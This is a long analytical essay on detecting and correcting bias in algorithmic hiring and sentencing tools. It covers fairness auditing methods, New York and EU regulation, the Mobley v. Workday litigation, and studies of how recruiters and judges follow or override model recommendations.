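When a test finds a disparity, the cause may still be unclear. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives an example from 2016, when white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. The history of segregation could explain why a rule about cost would produce that gap, but the gap alone doesn't rule out other causes. Even someone who knew the cause would still have to decide how much of the gap Amazon should correct, which is as much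 a political question as a statistical one.

Testers also find only the effects of attributes they think to vary. Narayanan describes a test of Retorio, a tool that rates job candidates on video. The tool gave the same video a much higher score when the testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. A test that only swapped names would have missed this. An automated search can try many more attributes, but a person or program still has to propose each one.

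The choice of groups matters in the same way. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research showing that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall figures while systematically screening out some groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius also raised the possibility that a model sorts people into new classes unrelated to race or sex, which comparisons by race and sex won't reveal.

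Often nobody has recorded applicants' race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses, and their mistakes tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a company selects 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The auditor has equal numbers of each and misclassifies one in five people in each group, regardless of whether the company selected them. The measured rate for "white" applicants is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 28 = 37.6%, and the rate for "Black" applicants is 30.4%. The measured ratio is 0.81, just above the 0.80 needed to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

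### What an auditor can guarantee by querying a model

An outside auditor who can't see a model's code or training data may still be able to submit files and record the results. The simplest method is to submit a random sample of files from each group and compare the selection rates. The number of files needed depends on the precision required, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many. A more complicated model doesn't require more files, so opacity isn't an obstacle to this test.

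*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method that can need fewer queries and reveals less about the model. The auditor submits two files at a time, such as a man's and a woman's. The model's owner answers +1 if the model selects only the man, −1 if it selects only the woman, and 0 if it selects both or neither.

The average answer over all pairs equals the gap in selection rates, however the auditor pairs the files. Suppose the model selects 40% of men and 24% of women, and the auditor pairs them at random. The model selects only the man in 30.4% of pairs (0.40 × 0.76) and only the woman in 14.4% (0.60 × 0.24). The difference is 16 percentage points, the same as the gap between 40% and 24%.

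The auditor doesn't query every pair. The method starts with all the patterns of answers that a model of a known type could produce, and discards those that conflict with the owner's answers. It queries a new pair only when the remaining patterns disagree about it. Ajarra and Basu prove that, except with a small probability δ (delta), the final pattern is wrong about no more than a share ε (epsilon) of pairs. The gap it implies is then off by at most 2ε. The number of queries needed is at most proportional to:

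(d + log(4/δ)) / ε

Here d measures how varied the possible patterns are. Halving ε roughly doubles this limit instead of quadrupling it. However, the auditor has to know what type of model the owner uses. For a large language model, the possible patterns may be so varied that the guarantee has little practical use.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained on data about defendants, borrowers and students. After 1,000 queries, it was generally much more accurate than simple sampling or building and auditing a copy of the model, although copying left almost no error when it succeeded. They also show that it is, in general, computationally hard to find a small set of such queries that would identify the model exactly. This result weakens the argument that an audit would reveal a trade secret to competitors.

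A model's owner might give false answers once the audit starts to show a gap. The auditor can counter this by querying many similar pairs and taking the most common answer, provided that the model usually treats similar pairs alike and the owner falsifies fewer than half the answers. In one test with a 40% chance of attack on each answer, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But this protection can require many more queries. By the method's formula, an audit of 1,000 queries with 40% of answers wrong would need about 530 repetitions of each query to keep the chance of failure at 5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover an owner who shows auditors a different model from the one it uses on applicants.

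Even if the owner answers honestly, the auditor can accurately measure only the gap in selection rates. The company that hires on unbroken work records would still pass. The auditor also needs a realistic pool of applicants and each applicant's group. Ajarra and Basu can show where a gap is largest, for example among defendants with several earlier arrests, but they warn against treating this as evidence that arrests caused the gap.

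### What New York and the EU require

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to make employers test their hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen people have had to get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The auditor groups people by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group being compared. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

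The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require paired tests, error rates, or figures on age or disability. The city doesn't let auditors infer race or sex when applicants don't state them, so those applicants appear only as a count of unknowns.

Few employers seem to have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence hiring enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't check that decision.

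The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city department responsible had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. People are unlikely to complain about a tool when they don't know an employer used it on them.

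The EU's AI Act will require more, but EU lawmakers have postponed its main duties for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and build it to keep logs. Employers will have to keep those logs for at least six months and disclose the system's use to applicants. Regulators will be able to demand the documentation and the training data, which could help them trace a disparity to its cause. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

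### Mobley v. Workday and access to the evidence

Where regulators do little, applicants have to seek evidence through the courts. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its hiring tools, and every employer had rejected him. He alleges that the tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Other plaintiffs have since joined him and added claims of sex discrimination.

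Mobley could see only the rejections and when they arrived. Some came outside business hours and within an hour of his application, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, and the alleged bias in Workday's training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

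A long run of rejections can make a claim of discrimination plausible, but it is far from proof. According to the plaintiffs' figures, employers made about 27 million job offers from 356 million applications submitted through Workday in 2024 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so 100 rejections in a row would be rare for someone with average chances. But an applicant with a 2% chance at each job would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections even without discrimination.

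On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of an expanded version of the case. She held that California's discrimination law could protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also allowed a claim that the tools can penalise people for signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

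The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups.

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could reveal much that applicants can't see, including which applicants the tools scored, their scores and what the employers then did. An expert could use those records to compare groups. If the expert could also run the tools, they might do a paired test, scoring Mobley's résumé once with Morehouse College and once with another college in its place, because the plaintiffs argue that Morehouse may have signalled his race.

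The plaintiffs have not obtained all of this. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because she found that Workday did not control it. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

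The plaintiffs did win access to demographic reports that Workday files about its workforce, because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. PYMNTS also reports that Workday had to produce historical data behind its audits. This may be consistent with the privilege ruling, which protected the lawyers' selection of data but not raw applicant data.

Lin upheld the privilege ruling in June. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the ruling a roadmap. The newsletter advises companies to have lawyers choose the data from the start and to keep these tests separate from any they run for regulators. A company that follows this advice could run thorough paired tests in private and publish only the ratios that New York requires.

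The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to sue on behalf of large classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's arguments, several of which rely on gaps in the evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

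Workday also points to a rough outcome test. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have rejections to report from both kinds of employer, and their declarations don't show whether the rejection rates differed.

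Getting the evidence also takes money and skilled lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California criticised Mobley's lawyers in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* because, two days before a major deadline, they had apparently done little of the necessary discovery. A federal agency might be better equipped, but although the EEOC supported Mobley early on, it had not itself sued any employer over the use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

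### Whether comparing groups misses the point

Narayanan thinks the most important questions would remain open even if auditors had all the data they wanted and every hiring tool passed. He argues that bias audits have become a ritual that lets vendors advertise their fairness without showing that their tools work or that anyone should use them.

A model that picks 30% of applicants at random passes all three kinds of test. Its selection rates are equal, it ignores sex and race, and it rejects the same share of good candidates, 70%, in every group. Narayanan has called some hiring tools "elaborate random number generators". He knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. He also thinks it demeans applicants to have to work out how to get a high score from a machine. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs, so people with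 low incomes bear most of this burden. An audit of one tool can't detect this inequality, because it compares only people who had to use the tool.

Narayanan makes a similar argument about bail. If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS scores, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit later. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention, a problem that comparing error rates by race would not have raised.

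The best reply is that comparing groups can expose a tool that is bad for everyone. By investigating a racial gap, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the health-care model had been trained on the wrong label, a mistake that also harmed sick white patients whose care had been cheap. Similarly, US hiring guidelines require employers to validate a selection method that has an adverse impact, so finding a disparity is a way to make an employer prove that its tool works.

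Narayanan accepts part of this. He thinks fairness measures can help diagnose problems, and he credits public scrutiny of discrimination with changes to Facebook's ad targeting and a British police risk tool. But the reply fails when a bad tool harms every group equally, as random selection does. Requiring evidence of job relevance, whether or not there is a disparity, would address much of his objection to hiring tools. His objection to using predictions in bail decisions would remain, since an accurate prediction may still be a poor reason to jail someone.

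### When an explanation adds something

Narayanan is particularly concerned that people often cannot challenge individual decisions. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on faulty data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Someone falsely accused needs to know which entry in their file is wrong, and learning that the system made false accusations at the same rate in every group wouldn't help them find it.

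An explanation can also reveal a rule that nobody thought to test. The company that hires on unbroken work records passes the selection-rate comparison and the paired test on sex, and it lacks the data for an error-rate comparison. If it had to tell applicants that it rejected them for a gap in their work record, some of the women would probably see the problem at once. The company would have to give the real reason, and even then, someone would still have to find out how well people with gaps do the job, perhaps by hiring some of them, to know whether the rule was fair.

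## What happens when people and models decide together

An employer whose hiring model passes every test can still produce an unfair shortlist, because a person usually makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Guidelines on hiring tools often rely on the reviewer to catch the model's mistakes.

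A reviewer may instead show automation bias, which is a tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Another risk is selective override, which means following the advice for some people and rejecting it for others in the same position. Either can hide where a disparity comes from. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to each of two companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
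| Men the model recommends | 60 | 60 |
| Women the model recommends | 45 | 60 |
| Men the recruiter invites | 60 | 60 |
| Women the recruiter invites | 45 | 45 |

At company A, the recruiter approves everyone on a biased model's list. At company B, the model recommends men and women equally, but the recruiter turns down 15 of the women it recommended. Both companies have a selection-rate ratio of 0.75, so an auditor who sees only the invitations can't tell them apart. An auditor who tests only the models will find nothing wrong at company B.

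Asking the recruiters may not reveal the bias. The recruiter at company A can honestly describe the strengths of every man invited without knowing that the model passed over equally good women. The recruiter at company B may believe that each of the 15 women lacked something.

### An experiment with biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people adopt a model's racial bias. They recruited US residents online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

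Two of the candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships, such as in a Black student association. All the candidates were men, and a separate group of raters had judged the work histories of the four qualified candidates to be about equally good. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were in the majority.

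Participants had no advice in their first scenario. In the next three, they saw simulated AI recommendations, and the researchers set how biased these were. The moderately biased advice favoured one group about three quarters of the time. When that group was white candidates, the bias matched the average the researchers had measured in three real language models. The severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group.

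The researchers excluded scenarios in which participants chose the unqualified candidate and scenarios affected by an error in the advice. That left 1,526 scenarios from 528 participants. The table shows the estimated chance that most of the candidates a participant picked were white.

| Advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
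| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without biased advice, participants chose white and other candidates at about the same rate. With moderately biased advice, their choices were about as biased as the advice. They resisted severely biased advice a little, but at least two of their three picks still came from the favoured group up to 90% of the time.

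Participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, since the four serious candidates were about equally good and one group had to come out ahead. The recommendations may have worked mainly as a tiebreaker. The experiment can't show how many people would have followed a model that recommended a clearly weaker white candidate over a stronger Black one.

Participants also seem to have been poor judges of how much the advice affected them. Some said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. Yet these participants' choices shifted by about 49 percentage points when severely biased advice went against common stereotypes, compared with about 4 points when it matched them by recommending white men for high-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they expect it. This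 part of the analysis was exploratory, but it gives an auditor reason to doubt a recruiter who claims to have ignored the model.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, such as "white" with "high status", and some employers use it in bias training. Participants who took the test first made less stereotyped choices. For example, they were 13 percentage points more likely to prefer Black candidates for high-paid jobs.

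This result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how much participants' choices differed between high-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant. The effect also didn't clearly depend on which advice participants saw, so the result doesn't show that taking the test protects people against a biased model. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. If taking the test helped, it may have done so by reminding participants of the stereotypes.

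### Recruiters and a model at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, the recruiter has first seen a list of 100 candidates chosen by a model that compares the text of each CV with the job advertisement. Jobindex trained the model on whether earlier candidates responded positively when contacted. The recruiter can go through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and only search.

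The study covered 58,765 jobs over 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for 21,695. For each month, Kaya and Bogers calculated a selection-rate ratio for women, counting everyone with a CV in the database as an applicant. The monthly ratios had these averages:

| Candidates | Ratio for women |
|---|---|
| All 100 on the model's list | 0.642 |
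| The model's top candidates | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| – found on the list | 0.791 |
| – found in their own later searches | 0.876 |

If a recruiter contacted n people for a job, the "top candidates" are the n people the model ranked highest on the list. Their ratio shows what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted them automatically.

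Men did better than women under every arrangement, but recruiters who used the list came closest to parity. With equal numbers of men and women in the database, they would have contacted about 85 women for every 100 men, compared with 81 for recruiters who didn't use the list. The difference between the ratios is 0.063 in the paper's text but 0.041 when calculated from its averages.

The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely. When they used the list, it was 0.734 for the CVs they saw in search results, 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted. The share of candidates who responded positively was, if anything, very slightly higher when selections were more balanced.

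The study doesn't show that using the model made recruiters fairer, because recruiters chose when to use it, based partly on the industry and on how difficult the job seemed. The model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they didn't use it. Opening the list can't have changed who was on it, so this gap of about 0.03 must come from differences between the jobs. Such differences could account for much of the 0.041.

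Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters. The recruiters could still react to proxies, such as a career break, but not to a woman's name, so the results may not apply to employers whose recruiters see names. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned some of its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could see names and photographs.

Another limit is that the ratios compare contacts with all available CVs, not with the CVs of qualified people. Suppose a database holds 1,000 men and 1,000 women, including 300 male and 100 female electricians. A recruiter who contacts 10% of the electricians of each sex contacts 30 men and 10 women. The ratio is 0.33, even though the recruiter treated male and female electricians alike.

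The mix of vacancies probably doesn't explain the whole gap at Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers also compared men and women within 87 job categories, and recruiters favoured men in 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 among electricians. It was 0.87 among nurses and midwives, although women made up about 70% of that category. But people in the same category can differ in qualifications, and the comparison didn't separate jobs where recruiters used the model from jobs where they skipped it.

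### Why the two hiring studies point in different directions

In the Washington experiment, biased advice made people's choices less fair, while at Jobindex, recruiters and the model together came closest to parity. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Jobindex recruiters' later searches raised the overall figure. The people they contacted from the model's list had a ratio of 0.791, slightly worse than when recruiters worked without it. Participants in the Washington experiment had to choose three of five people and could not search for others.

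The two groups also chose differently when they had no advice. The experiment's participants chose evenly, so biased advice could only move them away from parity, while Jobindex recruiters already contacted men more often.

Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality model, which Dell'Acqua describes as "falling asleep at the wheel". If people pay less attention when a model is good, improving it could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

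The Washington experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the advice, while the Jobindex study better shows how recruiters behave at work. The Jobindex recruiters contacted a group from the model's list that was more balanced than its top candidates. This suggests that human reviewers can reduce a model's bias, though these recruiters didn't remove it.

A fair list of candidates doesn't guarantee fair choices either. In another experiment that Kaya and Bogers cite, Andi Peng and colleagues gave people lists with a balanced mix of men and women. This reduced gender bias in the final choices for some occupations, but not for those where people had strong preferences.

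### What judges did with risk scores

Courts provide better evidence of selective override, because some record both the advice and the decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced a risk score in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The score added up points from a checklist of factors such as age, employment and criminal record. For the quarter of defendants with the lowest risk, the sentencing papers recommended an alternative such as probation or a shorter jail term. Judges could ignore the recommendation, and fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative received one.

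The scores still influenced judges. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were similar except for the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

To find the overall effect, the researchers compared eligible defendants before and after the change, using defendants the scores didn't cover as a comparison group. The share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison stayed the same. Judges seem to have become more lenient towards people with a recommendation and harsher towards those without one.

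Judges followed risk scores more closely for some defendants than for others. They spared defendants under 23 from jail 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Youth raises a person's risk score, but judges have traditionally treated young people as less to blame. Judges who override the score for only some defendants can therefore be pursuing a legitimate aim that the model leaves out.

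The racial pattern is harder to justify. In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score. The comparison controlled for the recommended sentence, the judge, and characteristics such as age and employment.

Introducing the scores did not clearly change the racial gap across the state, since judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in the gap. However, the 2019 version found that the gap widened in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

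A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions also found that judges overrode recommendations selectively. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges rejected recommended alternatives to jail more often when the defendant was Black. Among otherwise similar offenders, those who were Black were 6% less likely to receive an alternative, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Judges had previously treated women more leniently than men, and the recommendations did narrow that gap.

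### Why judges follow a recommendation

Judges may follow a recommendation without trusting the model behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had access to a label rating each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

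Albright compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who had no such recommendation. The share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Part of the increase may have come from judges who started considering the labels only when the law required it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

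Most judges learned nothing new about a defendant's risk from the recommendation, so Albright thinks it influenced them by protecting them from blame. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes are visible only when they involve releasing someone. A judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. Warning judges about the model's errors wouldn't remove this incentive, although following the recommendation to avoid blame can look like automation bias.

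In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation benefited Black defendants less than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The 2025 version leaves this result out of its abstract and introduction.

A gap of this kind can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a model recommends releasing 100 white and 100 Black defendants. One judge hears the cases of 80 white and 20 Black defendants and follows the recommendation 70% of the time for both groups. Another judge hears the other cases and follows it 40% of the time for both groups. Together they release 64 white and 46 Black defendants. An auditor would have to compare the judges as well as the defendants to find the cause.

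A tool's effect can also change. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail in Kentucky rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, but that the increase had faded by 2016. Judges in Virginia also seemed to rely less on risk scores over time. Auditors who study a tool soon after its launch may therefore learn little about how people use it later.

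### What records of overrides would show

An auditor could tell company A from company B if each had recorded the model's recommendation beside the recruiter's decision. The gap is already in the recommendations at company A, whereas at company B it appears when the recruiter acts on them. The auditor would also need to know each applicant's sex and which recruiter handled the file.

Virginia had unusually good records because courts sent the risk score, the recommended sentence and the actual sentence to a state commission's database. But the database didn't include race, so to study it, Stevenson and Doleac had to match the cases to separate court records.

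The records also lacked reasons for many of the overrides that mattered most. Virginia's judges had to explain a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the state's guidelines. For a low-risk defendant, the guidelines allowed both the usual jail sentence and the recommended alternative, so a judge could reject the alternative without saying why.

Kentucky required judges to give a reason for an override, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*. Even if a stated reason isn't the real one, an auditor can check whether the judge applies it to Black and white defendants alike.

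A log of overrides is less useful for finding automation bias, because a recruiter who always defers to the model leaves no overrides to examine. Agreement alone doesn't prove deference, since the recruiter might have made the same choice without the model. An employer could ask recruiters to record their own choices for a sample of files before they see the model's advice. If their final choices then move towards the model's, and do so more for men than for women, that is evidence that the advice is creating a gap between them.

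Even a complete log doesn't show whether an override was a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this for bail judges using the partly random assignment of cases. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness, and seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Banning overrides would prevent many errors, but also the corrections these judges make.

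## Whether biased people or biased models are easier to correct

An employer can use a log of recommendations and overrides to find out whether its model or its recruiters are putting women at a disadvantage. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) argued that correcting such bias is much simpler when the fault is in a model. He wrote that software can be updated, but that the "wetware" in our brains has so far proved much less pliable.

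In a newspaper column, Mullainathan compared his résumé experiment with the health-care study. After the résumé experiment, he and Bertrand couldn't tell which companies were at fault and had no dependable way to change managers' minds. After the health-care study, the researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype without the bias they had found. The researchers also offered health systems free help building a fairer model, and many accepted.

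Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a split between "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers", who think AI should not be used for some high-stakes decisions, however well it is repaired. Fortune (2019) reported a more practical doubt from Manish Raghavan, who had led a study of 19 companies selling hiring software. The companies said their customers were becoming more diverse, but Raghavan pointed out that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones.

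### Training people out of bias

Many organisations try to correct biased staff by training them. Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues combined 260 samples in *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training* and found an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 65% of untrained people. But the effects were largest on how participants felt about the training and what they had learned. They were smaller on attitudes and on behaviour, which is what matters to an applicant.

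A meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) examined attempts to reduce implicit bias across 492 studies with 87,418 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The attempts changed people's scores on tests of implicit bias, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and generally made only a trivial difference to behaviour.

*The mixed effects of online diversity training*, by Chang, Milkman and colleagues, reports similar results from a field experiment at an international organisation. The researchers found some change in attitudes but little in behaviour. The training took 68 minutes on average, and they tracked behaviour for up to 20 weeks, according to the British Psychological Society.

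One longer programme, "habit-breaking" training, teaches people to notice and counter their own stereotypes. In the first trial, with 91 students, it lowered scores on an implicit association test for at least eight weeks, according to *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*. When Forscher and colleagues (2017) repeated the trial with 292 people, scores fell again in the trained group, but they also fell in the untrained group.

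Timing may be part of the problem. Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* that training tends to be generic and to come long before any important decision. They tested training designed to address this and report more diverse hiring, which they call a proof of concept. More diverse hiring isn't the same as less biased hiring, but the researchers did measure actual hires rather than managers' questionnaire answers.

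Mullainathan's pessimism about changing minds therefore looks largely justified. Long-term evidence also supports it. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2017) combined US field experiments on hiring since 1989 and found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants over 25 years.

### Changing the hiring process

An employer can also change how recruiters interview without trying to change their attitudes. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale. Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth (1998) found in a meta-analysis that interviewers rated Black and Hispanic applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation below white applicants on average, and that the gaps were smaller in structured interviews. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the candidates, so these figures don't measure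 how much bias the structure removed.

Structuring interviews has a clearer benefit for accuracy. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that scores from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

Erasmus University Rotterdam reports that when 112 human resources professionals assessed job seekers from a standardised form instead of a CV, they disagreed with each other less and seemed less influenced by a sense of having something in common with an applicant. A review of 38 studies from workplaces, courts, hospitals and schools, summarised by the UK research centre CREST, found that redesigning the decision process reduced bias more reliably than trying to change the people who make the decisions.

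Hiding applicants' names is a simple change to hiring, but its results are less predictable. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) classes it as deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to know something that might distort a judgement. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans (2012) found that anonymous applications in Gothenburg, Sweden, raised the chance of an interview for women and for people of non-Western origin, but only the women also received more job offers.

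In a French experiment, by contrast, anonymous résumés widened the gap between minority and other candidates. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) randomly assigned employers who had volunteered for the study to receive either ordinary or anonymous résumés. With ordinary résumés, about 1 in 10 minority candidates got an interview, compared with 1 in 8 other candidates. With anonymous ones, it was about 1 in 22 and 1 in 6. The employers who volunteered may already have been making allowances for minority candidates, for example by overlooking a gap in their work history, and couldn't do this when they didn't know which candidates belonged to a minority. Recruiters at Jobindex don't see names either, and they still contacted women less often than men.

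These results slightly weaken Mullainathan's contrast between updating a model and changing people's hearts and minds, because an employer can introduce a scoring form without changing hearts or minds. The French result also shows why someone has to measure the effect afterwards, and measuring it takes much longer with recruiters than with a model.

### Showing people their own bias in a model

A model trained on a person's decisions can help correct that person's biases. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, made this argument about Amazon's recruiting tool. If the tool had learned to mark women down from the company's own past decisions, then it reflected a bias the company already had, and blaming or discarding the tool would not remove that bias.

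*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested whether people notice their own biases when an algorithm reflects them. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, for example on how trustworthy a driver seemed. They saw relevant details, such as star ratings, and details that shouldn't matter, such as a driver's photograph or a host's name that suggested a race.

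Participants then saw a summary of either their own ratings or the ratings of an algorithm trained on their ratings. The researchers explained the bias that might be present, and participants judged how much it had affected the ratings. They saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the "algorithm's" ratings were their own with a false label, and even when they could earn a bonus for judging accurately. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other people's decisions.

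The pattern fits the bias blind spot. People can search their own thoughts for bias, but they have to judge an algorithm by its results, as they would a colleague. The participants with the largest blind spots were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves. Participants thought star ratings had influenced both sets of decisions equally, so the label didn't make them more critical of everything.

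In the last experiment, all the participants saw their own ratings, labelled either as theirs or as an algorithm's, and could change them. Morewedge writes in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that participants were more likely to correct the ratings labelled as an algorithm's, and that those ratings ended up less biased.

Participants corrected existing ratings after someone had told them which bias to look for, but the experiment didn't test whether they would rate the next driver more fairly. Morewedge accepts that the work is at an early stage, according to Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*. An employer could try the idea by training a model on each recruiter's past choices and showing the recruiter how the model treats men and women with the same qualifications.

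### How fast models' biases have changed
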